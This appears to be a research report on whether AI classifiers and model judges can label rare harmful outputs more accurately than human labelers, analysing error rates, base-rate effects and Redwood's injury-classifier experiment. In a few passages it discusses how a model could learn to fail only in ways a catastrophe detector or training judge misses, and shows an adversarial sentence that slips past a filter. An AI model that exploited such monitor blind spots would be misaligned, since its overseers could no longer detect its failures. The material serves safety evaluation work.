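# AI classifiers and model judges in place of human labelers of rare failures

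## Rare failures and the judges proposed to label them

Developers of AI models increasingly use automated judges instead of people to read a model's outputs and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. This report asks whether such judges can make fewer errors than people on rare failures, which are unacceptable outputs that occur in a very small share of cases, such as one in ten thousand. People make labeling mistakes far more often than that. A labeler who is wrong about one output in a hundred makes about a hundred mistakes for every such failure, so the failures can easily be lost among the mistakes. An automated judge might make fewer mistakes, or it might make the same ones faster and at lower cost.

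### Why adversarial training needs a judge

Ordinary training improves a model's average behaviour, but the model can still fail badly on rare inputs. One remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and train it on them. *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) describes this as a game between an agent and an adversary that controls what the agent observes. After each round, an "oracle" decides whether the transcript contains a catastrophe, an event too bad to allow even once. If it does, the transcript goes into the agent's training data with a penalty, and the adversary earns a reward. The agent acts in the real world only after the adversary has failed to cause a catastrophe for a fixed number of consecutive rounds.

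The procedure depends on an oracle that can recognise bad behaviour when an input provokes it. Christiano thought a person could be the oracle for weak AI systems. But a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human reader, so for such systems he wanted the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the model being trained.

Cost is the other reason to look for alternatives to human labelers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) has the user review each failure the search finds, and warns that this could require more labels than anyone can afford. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues assumed that some process could detect catastrophes in any new example, but not that it would be cheap enough to run on every example. They reasoned that a developer might pay people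 to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely during training, but could not do so for hundreds of millions in deployment.

Nobody has shown how to build a judge that fully meets the need. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes a "catastrophe detector" that has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe and that a useful model would almost never trigger, but the Center's researchers acknowledge that they do not know how to build one. Their default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model inspect the stronger model's proposed action, with more time to think and the ability to question the stronger model and run its own experiments. They point out that even a low chance of detecting a type of catastrophe is much better than none, because the model's failures then still leave a trace. A model that can tell that the detector never catches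 a certain type could fail in that way and look safe throughout.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* is a research agenda on models that perform well in training and then behave badly on some input in deployment. It treats acceptability as a minimum standard: if a model always meets it and also earns a high reward on average, "we can be happy." A dull answer can therefore be acceptable, and the judge has to catch the intolerable ones.

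### What the judge does

A judge may supply training labels, filter outputs while a model is in use, or measure how often a model fails. The same software can do all three, but an error has different consequences in each job.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a judge that would label whether the model behaved well on each newly found input, or refer the case to a stronger reviewer. The judge would also help choose which inputs are worth training on. If the judge passes a failure, training may reinforce that failure, and if it flags a harmless output, training may make the model needlessly cautious.

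A filter's errors reach users, and how many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. Shutting a system down because a judge flagged something would require extremely high confidence in each flag, according to the DeepMind report, while replacing a suspicious output with a safer one is a milder response. Ziegler and colleagues could let their filter for injuries in fiction discard about a quarter of harmless sentences with little loss of quality, because the story generator wrote replacements. False alarms are less acceptable with Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen chatbot conversations for dangerous content, because a user with an innocent question sees the refusal. Developers can save money with a cascade, in which a cheap judge flags liberally and more careful judges re-examine only what it flagged.

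Judges used for measurement work away from the user. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at MagicSchool AI, whose classroom products serve millions of teachers. The judges work offline and send flags to analysts, while a separate moderation system handles live conversations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest draws a daily sample of what users saw and has a language model label it, to estimate the share of views that went to policy-violating content. A judge used this way can be wrong on many individual items and still be useful, provided someone knows its false positive and false negative rates.

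The DeepMind report recommends using different techniques for training a model and for checking it afterwards. If bad behaviour disappears after training against a judge, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways that this judge cannot detect.

### Kinds of judge

A classifier learns from labelled examples to score each output, and it flags outputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms.

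A prompted model grader is a general language model given instructions that describe what counts as a failure. Pinterest's labeler, for example, receives the content and a policy description that specialists have reviewed, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level.

A rubric grader is a model grader whose instructions include explicit criteria, often with examples. MagicSchool runs 21 of them, and each checks for one fault, such as a false factual claim or excessive praise.

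A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its output text. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. The DeepMind report favours using such internal evidence in monitoring, and suggests that developers consider withholding it from the judge used in training so that the evidence stays informative.

### A million outputs, one hundred failures

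Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 100 are failures. A judge reads them all, catches 90 of the failures, and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable outputs.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Four quantities describe the situation:

- Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are true failures: 100 in a million, or 0.01%.
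- The miss rate is the share of true failures that the judge passes: 10 in 100, or 10%. Statisticians call it the false negative rate, and its complement, the 90% caught, is the judge's recall or sensitivity.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge flags: 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures: 90 in 10,089, or about 0.9%.

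When failures are rare enough, a judge that catches nine in ten of them and wrongly flags only one acceptable output in a hundred is still wrong in more than 99% of its flags, because acceptable outputs vastly outnumber failures. Precision equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where p is prevalence, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate. When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision is low.

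Better recall barely raises precision, which would still be only 1% if the judge caught all 100 failures. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises precision to about 8%, and the rate has to fall to 0.01%, equal to the prevalence, for roughly half the flags to be real. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The judge in the table is right on 99.0% of outputs, while a judge that passed everything would be right on 99.99% and catch no failures.

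A person with the same error rates would produce the same table. The effect has long been known in medicine, and overlooking it is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to predictions of violent crime, notes that even good screening tests give many false alarms when a condition is rare.

Published tests of AI monitors often use a much higher prevalence than the one in ten thousand of the running example. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that go rogue, reports a model grader with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false alarm rate. With rogue behaviour in 8.1% of cases, the grader's precision is about 60%, but at one in ten thousand it would fall to about 0.2%. A rule-based detector on the same benchmark reached 86% recall but flagged 78% of harmless cases, so its precision was only 9% even at the benchmark's prevalence.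 *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can foresee unethical actions before they happen, likewise assumes a prevalence of 8%. It sets targets of a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, and no model it evaluated met both.

MagicSchool's experience is close to the running example. Rohlfs and colleagues ran their 21 judges on 2,482 synthetic test cases and got 4,002 flags. A review confirmed 24 of them, a precision of 0.6%. The team then rewrote rubrics so that doubtful cases pass, chose a model for each judge, and usually required several runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag. The flags fell to 88, 43 of them real. The improvement is large, but the team had tuned the judges on those same cases. To check for misses, they ran the final judges on 570 invented failures. The judges caught all of them, but each failure was deliberately unambiguous,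 so the miss rate on subtler failures is unknown.

Low prevalence distorts measurement too. Using the share of flagged outputs in the table as the failure rate would give 1.01%, about a hundred times the true figure. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, which subtracts the false alarm rate from the share flagged, then divides by recall minus the false alarm rate. In this case, (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) recovers the true rate of 0.01%. The correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false alarm rate. An estimate of 1.01% instead of 1% would make the corrected failure rate negative. This is why Pinterest's team tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms while keeping recall above a minimum. For that team, a 0.1% false alarm rate makes about half of all detections false when prevalence is 0.1%.

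### What "human level" can mean

Counting errors requires a reference label, the label treated as correct. Several people usually supply it, either by majority vote or through adjudication, in which a more trusted person settles disagreements. A claim that a judge's error rate is below human level can therefore mean several things.

The weakest version of the claim that a judge outperforms humans is that it makes fewer errors than one typical labeler. Both can be scored against a panel's labels, but the result depends heavily on who the labeler was. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that claims of superhuman performance on language tasks were poorly grounded, and recommended that researchers report, among other things, how many annotators they hired.

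A stronger claim is that the judge labels more accurately than the panel. Showing this requires a more accurate reference than the panel's own labels, such as labels from experts with more time. When the panel's labels are the reference, every disagreement counts as the judge's mistake, even when the judge is right.

A judge's errors against the truth matter most, but they may be unobservable. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show that human labels can still put bounds on accuracy. If labelers tend to be right on the same cases, their average accuracy can be no higher than the square root of their average rate of agreement, counting each labeler's agreement with themselves. A judge's agreement with the panel gives a lower bound on the judge's accuracy. When that lower bound is above the upper bound for the labelers, the judge is more accurate than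 the average labeler. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found in simulations that a model can agree with a labeler more often than two labelers agree with each other.

The floor assumes that where the panel is wrong, the judge is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the panel's mistake. This assumption matters a great deal for rare failures, and it may not hold if the judge was trained on the panel's labels and learned its mistakes. Even when it holds, the method certifies overall accuracy, which is almost useless for measuring how well a judge catches rare failures. If three labelers each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable outputs, independently of one another, their ceiling is about 99%. In the running example, a judge that passes everything would agree with their majority vote more than 99.9% of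 the time, so it would be certified without catching a single failure. For rare failures, "better than human" has to mean a lower miss rate at a comparable false alarm rate, or the reverse.

### Two views of automated judges

One view is that judges can beat human labelers, because a system that applies the same standard to every output need not repeat the lapses of the people whose labels it learned from. A second view is that judges share the blind spots of the models they judge. On this view, error correlation (the degree to which two systems err on the same cases more often than chance predicts) is highest where a second opinion is most needed. On either view, a developer who relies on a judge needs to know its miss rate and false alarm rate, and can try to estimate them from a human-labeled sample. The developer must then either show that the errors are small enough to ignore or correct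 for them, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes for estimates of a model's failure rate.

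## How accurate human labelers were in the injury classifier experiment

In 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began training a classifier to stop a story-writing model from producing text in which characters are injured. Redwood chose this task partly because non-experts would find the failures easy to recognise. People labeled all of the training and test data, and Ziegler and colleagues published how often two labelers disagreed about the same text. Those counts allow a rough estimate of how many failures a human labeler misses.

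### The task and the labelers

The generator, a language model that Redwood Research had fine-tuned on fan fiction, read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce a physical injury to any character. The classifier scored each proposed sentence for injury, and the system drew new sentences until one scored below the threshold, giving up after 100 attempts. In a 2021 project description, Redwood said it wanted a model that "never" writes an injury, though its staff were unsure how many nines of reliability that should mean. Surge AI, a company that supplied some of the labelers, put the target at 99.999%.

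Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a future AI system might cause. Redwood Research described two simpler versions of the problem of controlling AI systems when it announced the results in May 2022. In the first, no single action can do great harm, but people struggle to tell good actions from bad ones. In the second, a single action can be catastrophic, but people can judge any given action easily, if slowly or at high cost. The injury task was of the second kind, and Ziegler and colleagues trusted a group of contractors, who read short passages, to detect any catastrophe.

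Redwood gave labelers a fairly precise definition. They had to answer "Yes" if, on the most natural reading, a living person or animal was injured in the new sentence, or the sentence revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. The fan fiction included cases that Redwood had not foreseen. For example, damage to robots and skeletons did not count, so labelers had to ask about vampires and the Terminator.

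More than 100 people took part, but 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels. Redwood first tested each labeler on ten snippets (a snippet is the three-sentence prompt plus the new sentence) whose correct answers its staff had already decided, and later audited some of the labeler's work. In the training set, 89% of the snippets had only one labeler. In the test set, two people labeled every snippet, and a more trusted auditor settled their disagreements.

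### What the classifiers missed

The main test set held 100,033 snippets that Redwood drew without selecting for violence. Of these, 2,447 (2.4%) had a final label of injurious, which made injuries about 245 times as common as a failure that occurs once in ten thousand outputs. The two labelers disagreed on 391 snippets, or 0.391%.

Redwood tested four classifiers on this set. It trained the baseline on story snippets alone, then added adversarial examples in three stages: snippets contractors wrote to fool the classifier, machine paraphrases of those, and snippets contractors rewrote with software that suggested word changes.

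| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | False alarm rate | Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| With hand-written attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 |
| With assisted rewrites added | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 |

The miss rates are so low because Redwood set very strict thresholds. The final classifier rejected any sentence that scored above 0.18% for injury. Adversarial training made no measurable difference on these ordinary snippets.

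The figures in the last column are corrected for prompts that lead to injuries so often that the system has to draw many sentences before the classifier accepts one. Each draw is another chance for the classifier to pass an injury by mistake. Ziegler and colleagues therefore drew 100 new sentences for a prompt and weighted the prompt by how rarely the classifier accepted them, so a prompt with one acceptance in ten counted ten times. For the final classifier, the 95% interval around 2.2 runs from 0 to 5.6, and they warned that the true rate could be substantially higher because their sample might lack a few heavily weighted failures.

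### What 391 disagreements imply

The estimates below are this report's own, calculated from Redwood's published counts on the assumption that labelers err independently of one another and that the auditor was always right.

Suppose first that a labeler has the same probability e of erring on every snippet. Two labelers disagree when exactly one of them errs, so 2e(1 − e) = 0.00391, and e is about 0.2%. One labeler would then miss about 5 of the 2,447 injuries. Both would miss a given injury with probability e², which gives an expected 0.01 or so injuries missed by both in the whole test set, so the reference labels would be almost perfect.

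If labelers never flagged a harmless snippet, all 391 disagreements would fall on injurious ones. Each labeler's miss rate m would then satisfy 2m(1 − m) = 391/2,447, which makes m about 9%. Each labeler would miss more than 200 injuries, including about 19 that both missed. Because the labelers agreed on those 19, nobody would have sent them to the auditor, and the test set would list them as harmless.

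The truth is probably somewhere in between. People raise false alarms, but they are surely more likely to overlook an indirect injury than to imagine one in a conversation about watches. The auditor's rulings would help narrow the range, since every dispute that ended in "injurious" was a miss by one labeler. But they would not cover injuries that both labelers missed, because a shared mistake produces no disagreement. There could be more than 19 of these if labelers tend to overlook the same indirect injuries.

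Under either assumption, the final classifier missed a smaller share of injuries than a single labeler did. Its 2 recorded misses are 0.08% of the total, while the labeler missed 0.2% under the first assumption and 9% under the second. The first difference, 2 misses against 5, could easily be luck. The second is large, and would still be large if the classifier had also missed all 19 of the hidden injuries, because 21 misses would be under 1%.

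The classifier missed very little, but it raised far more false alarms than the labelers did. Even if every disagreement was a false alarm, each labeler wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of harmless snippets, while the final classifier wrongly flagged 24.5% of them, or about 24,000. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the classifier was better than a person at a similar false alarm rate. A labeler told to flag anything faintly suspicious might also have missed very little.

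The same arithmetic shows that the reference labels were not accurate enough to establish how good the classifier was. If both labelers missed an injury, the test would count a pass by the classifier as correct and a flag as a false alarm. The test recorded 2 failures among the sentences the classifier accepted. If the classifier had also passed 19 injuries that both labelers missed, the true number would be 21, about ten times as many.

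Better labels would have been expensive. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the baseline filter by random sampling would take 30,000 labeled outputs and cost about $10,000. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan (2022) asked why the team had not labeled a separate set of filtered outputs for each classifier. Ziegler answered that this would have taken four times as many labels, and that two labels on each of 100,000 snippets had already been expensive.

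### Disagreement over what counts as an injury

Some of the recorded errors are disagreements about what counts as an injury. Redwood's researchers reread the four injurious snippets that at least one of the four classifiers had missed, and judged only one of them clearly injurious. The final classifier had caught that one but missed two of the others. In one, a character tells another, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you." The researchers thought the second character had probably been hurt or ill, but could have been drunk. The other snippet mentions a "past life", which implies that somebody once died.

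The labeling form for the test sets made such cases harder to settle because labelers had to answer yes or no, even to passages they might have called unclear. Labelers of the training data could answer "Unsure", which Redwood treated as "injurious" to make the classifier cautious. A misunderstanding with the labeling company left this option out of the main test set, and Redwood then removed it from the adversarial test set for consistency.

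Ziegler told Filan that the definition of injury had been too broad. Counting ambiguous passages as injuries made sense for training, but it meant the test measured the classifier on very difficult borderline cases. He would have preferred to define the true catastrophe narrowly and use a broader definition for training, as a safety margin. The narrower definition would make it easier to tell whether a labeler had missed an injury or disagreed about what counted as one.

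Labelers disagreed much more often on adversarial snippets. Ziegler and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 10.2%, but they also count 351 disputes, which would be 22% of the 1,584 adversarial test snippets they list, so the rate may have been higher. Contractors had rewritten injurious snippets until the classifier passed them, often by making the injury less direct. In one, a man promises to report a wounding by texting about the weather, and the new sentence is a text that forecasts snow. Contractors were supposed to submit only snippets that were still clearly injurious, but only 84% of their submissions were labeled injurious in the end. Redwood reasoned that it needed people to check the snippets, because any language model that could spot the classifier's mistakes would itself have made a better classifier.

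Researchers using the software for rewriting snippets also found injuries that the classifier missed but any attentive reader would catch. After about an hour of attempts, one researcher got a sentence past the classifier that begins "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and then turns to camouflaged ships. The classifier's low miss rate on ordinary snippets is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles snippets designed to fool it. Redwood later added a note to its announcement, calling the tone overly positive given the "somewhat weak results".

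### Human disagreement in 2025 and 2026

Redwood's labelers agreed unusually well compared with those in recent work on harmful outputs. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Redwood's counts imply a kappa of about 0.92 on ordinary snippets, assuming both labelers flagged similar numbers of them.

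In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people judge whether each of 1,050 chatbot responses complied with a malicious request. The two people agreed on 92.57% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.66, but overall agreement, like overall accuracy, can hide large differences on the harmful responses. One person marked 161 responses as harmful and the other 103. Both marked only 93 of the 171 that at least one of them marked, or 54%, compared with at least 84% in Redwood's ordinary test set. If the first person was right throughout, the second missed 42% of the harmful responses, and if the second was right, the first missed 10%.

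Disputed responses can also make up much of the set finally labeled harmful. *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, had raters label 525 responses as harmful or safe. They disagreed on 27.2%, and kappa averaged 0.31. A fifth rater judged the 143 disputed responses and found 57 of them harmful, which raised the overall harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%. Nearly half of the responses finally labeled harmful had therefore been disputed. In Redwood's test set, that share was at most 16%.

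People seem to find prompts easier to label than outputs. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, two people agreed on 91.0% to 94.4% of their decisions about prompts (kappa 0.82 to 0.89). *SalamahBench* considered this high enough to have one person label each of the remaining 10,254 prompts. In *BabelSafe* (2026), which covers 13 language settings, individual annotators matched the dataset's label on 88.1% of the original queries but only 72.6% of the responses. A language model had produced the dataset's labels, so some mismatches may be its mistakes. Even prompts are hard to label near the boundary. When *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected human labels for prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, kappa was 0.55.

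Agreement also depends on which model wrote the outputs. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports agreement on harm ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Alpha was 0.80 overall, 0.82 for outputs from GPT-4o, and 0.53 for outputs from Claude Sonnet 3.5. A developer who measures labelers' agreement on one model's outputs can't assume it will be the same for the next model's.

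More expertise does not necessarily make labels more reliable. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages, using a shared rubric. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage.

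The psychiatrists disagreed at least partly because they took different clinical approaches. Some consistently rated responses higher than others did, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared more about keeping the patient engaged, and the third gave weight to cultural context. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings only produces an arithmetic compromise between the three approaches, and that recruiting more raters would not resolve the disagreement. Redwood, by contrast, could send a dispute to an auditor because it had written the definition of injury and could say which answer was right.

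## The view that judges can make fewer errors than human labelers

Some labeling mistakes are slips, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, and the labeler would probably get the same output right on another day. Others come from a misunderstanding that many labelers share, and those labelers would make them again. The case for automated judges is strongest for slips, which training, repetition and voting can all reduce.

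### Learning from labels that contain mistakes

A classifier can be more accurate than the people who labeled its training data. Suppose labelers miss 10% of failures and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable outputs, with both kinds of error made at random. Then about 90% of a large group of similar failures will be labeled "failure", as will about 1% of a large group of similar acceptable outputs. A classifier that learns to predict the label will therefore score the failures near 0.9 and the acceptable outputs near 0.01, and a threshold between those scores separates them.

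This works only if the mistakes are random. Suppose labelers overlook 95% of one kind of failure, such as injuries that the text only hints at. The classifier will score those failures near 0.05, and more labels will only bring the scores closer to that number. A very low threshold might still catch them, but it would also cause more false alarms. If labelers overlook all of them, no threshold can catch them without flagging almost everything else.

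Averaging out labeling mistakes is harder when failures are rare. If one output in ten thousand is a failure, about 99% of the outputs these labelers marked as failures in the training data would be mislabeled. A classifier can still learn from such data if the false alarms are scattered among all sorts of outputs while the real failures resemble one another. But it needs many examples of each kind of failure. When a kind appears only once, there are no other examples to offset a mistake in its label.

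Redwood's injury classifier fits this account, since most of its training snippets were labeled by only one person, yet it probably missed a smaller share of injuries than a single labeler would. Its very strict threshold could also explain this, and the published counts aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Applying one rule to every output

People given the same written rule often apply it differently. For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, physicians judged whether a chatbot's responses met criteria that physicians had written. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

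An automated judge would remove the differences between strict and lenient labelers, which accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in physicians' verdicts. Another 15.8% came from the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

The large remainder could be slips, which a judge might avoid, or considered differences of opinion, which it can't settle. Each physician judged a given case only once, so the data can't show how much of each there was. Fuller context and clearer wording might remove some of the disagreement without any automation. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

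Model graders aren't perfectly consistent either. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. When its grader judged the same response against the same criterion twice, its verdicts differed in 7.3% of cases. Two physicians disagree far more often, though a fairer comparison would ask one physician to judge the same case twice.

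Consistent grading also doesn't help when the rule is wrong. One HealthBench case about chest pain came from Brazil, and its machine-translated criteria required the response to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 responses written for a Japanese user met that requirement. After physicians changed the number to 119, which is correct in Japan, 48 of them did. Hisada and colleagues also found mistakes in the original rubrics, including one that deducted points for good first-aid advice. A person might notice that such a rule is absurd and ignore it, but a grader that follows its instructions will make the same mistake on every response.

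### Reading everything, and choosing a threshold

A model judge doesn't tire and can read every output, which can matter more than its accuracy on any one output. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are failures. A person who labels perfectly but has time to read only 10,000 outputs, chosen at random, will find one failure on average. A judge that reads all million but misses half the failures will find 50.

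A classifier also gives its developer precise control over the balance between misses and false alarms. The developer can score a labeled sample once, count both kinds of error at every possible threshold, and choose the threshold with the preferred balance. Human labelers can be more cautious too, but each will interpret an instruction to "flag anything doubtful" differently, and the developer can't measure its effect on their error rates without having them label another sample.

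But if a judge's scores for subtle failures overlap heavily with its scores for harmless outputs, no threshold will separate them, and the developer can only choose whether to miss more failures or flag more harmless outputs.

### Voting

A majority vote among several judges can correct one judge's mistake. If three judges each err independently on 10% of outputs, the majority is wrong only when at least two err on the same output. The probability of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With five judges it falls to 0.9%.

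Voting can have a large effect when failures are rare. The table compares voting rules for three independent judges when one output in ten thousand is a failure. Each judge misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs.

| Rule for raising a flag | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge flags | 10% | 1% | 0.9% |
| At least two of three flag | 2.8% | 0.03% | 25% |
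| Any of three flags | 0.1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| All three flag | 27% | 0.0001% | 99% |

The benefit of a majority vote depends on how independent the judges' errors are. Suppose all the judges get the same difficult 5% of outputs wrong and err independently on the rest, with each judge still wrong on 10% overall. The majority of three now errs on 5.8% of outputs and the majority of five on 5.1%, and adding more judges can't bring the rate below 5%. MagicSchool's requirement that several runs of one judge agree can therefore filter out chance variation between runs, but not a misreading of the rubric that recurs in every run.

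Majority voting can also increase the number of missed failures. If each of three independent judges catches only 20% of a certain kind of failure, at least two of them will catch it about 10% of the time. Majority voting helps catch only those failures that each judge catches more than half the time. For failures that most judges miss, a developer would do better to investigate every case that any judge flags and accept the extra false alarms.

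### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model labels as well as a person. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets each person aside in turn and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees more closely with the others. The model passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the people.

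A model can win the test even if it does somewhat worse than the person, because the test includes an allowance for the model being cheaper. The researcher measures how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. The model wins if its figure is significantly higher than the person's minus the allowance. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 10 percentage points when the model would replace crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.

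They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets that ranged from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. At least one model passed on eight of the ten, but none passed at comparing chatbot conversations or rating summaries. Results also varied within a dataset. In the one on responses to queer teenagers seeking emotional support, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the dataset's ten questions, which tended to need more emotional or contextual understanding.

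The results depended largely on the allowance. With an allowance below 5 points, the four models that Calderon and colleagues examined failed on every dataset but one. With more than 30 points, nearly all passed. The results support the claim that these models, which are now old, were often good enough for their price, but they don't show that the models made fewer errors than people. To test that, the researchers recommend using no allowance and a set of known correct answers.

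In one of their datasets, human experts rated summaries for factual consistency, and 89% of the ratings were the top score. Mistral-v3, a small open model, was the only model to pass, because it too gave mostly top scores. Its ratings had a correlation of just 0.12 with the experts' across the whole dataset. A judge for rare failures could likewise pass by calling almost everything acceptable. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the uncommon labels, which would make this harder.

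They also combined several models and prompts by voting, but this did no better than a single model that had seen four labeled examples in its prompt. Voting would be expected to help more if the judges were independent.

### Faults that human reviewers missed

Better evidence that a judge can make fewer errors than people comes from tasks where the right answer is already known. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them. The researchers then compared how often CriticGPT and other contractors found those bugs.

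Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to their limited knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. A judge might also write longer reviews and have more of the relevant knowledge than people who label rare failures. The test was somewhat unfavourable to the model critics, because the contractors who inserted the bugs had to check that a model critic sometimes missed them.

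The critics also invented far more problems than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more bugs but raised more false alarms, and the researchers could adjust this balance by rewarding longer or shorter lists of criticisms. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. A team that wants few misses and few false alarms might therefore have people check a critic's flags.

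McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the criticism and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without criticisms, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic evidently picked out worse answers, though confident criticisms may also have persuaded some contractors to lower their ratings.

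As models improved, researchers began using them to check tests that people had written. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 model the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, along with the official answers and some models' responses. People found that about 30 of the questions were faulty. When o1 flagged a question as faulty, it was right 98% of the time. With so few faulty questions, one more mistaken flag would lower that figure by about three points.

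The faults were not very hard to detect. About 28 of the 30 were failures of the automatic grading, such as marking "$7.00" wrong because the listed answer was "$7". Truong and colleagues give no miss rate for o1. If one question in ten thousand had been faulty, instead of 30 in a hundred, the same ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones would have given a precision of about 1%.

In another part of the project, the researchers used statistics instead of a language model. They looked for questions that strong models tended to get wrong and weaker ones right, which suggests that the question is faulty. They gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions were faulty. On GSM8K, the expert found 16 faulty questions that an earlier human review had left in place. That review had not looked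 for grading faults, so some of the 16 may be faults it was not trying to find.

### Physicians and model graders

In medicine, a model grader can appear to outperform physicians because of how researchers set up the comparison. OpenAI's original check of HealthBench used GPT-4.1 as the grader. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, with both figures between 55% and 75%.

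Hisada and colleagues obtained higher figures with newer models. Two physicians who had not created the case judged whether a chatbot's response met each criterion, and a further review settled their disagreements. The researchers scored nine graders against the final labels using F1, which combines precision and recall, and gave equal weight to the "met" and "not met" verdicts. The graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851, while the two physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

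Those figures do not show that the graders were more accurate than the physicians, because the graders were compared with the final labels, while each physician was compared only with another physician's unreviewed labels. The physicians' accuracy against the final labels can be roughly estimated from how often they agreed with each other, which was on 75.6% of the items they both judged. If the review did not change the labels they agreed on, then each disagreement made exactly one physician wrong, and on average they matched the final labels on 87.8% of items (75.6% plus half of the remaining 24.4%). That is higher than any grader's score, although F1 and percentage agreement are not quite the same measure.

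However, the corrected comparison favours the physicians, because most of the final labels came from their judgments, including any mistakes they shared. It remains unclear whether the graders or the physicians make fewer errors.

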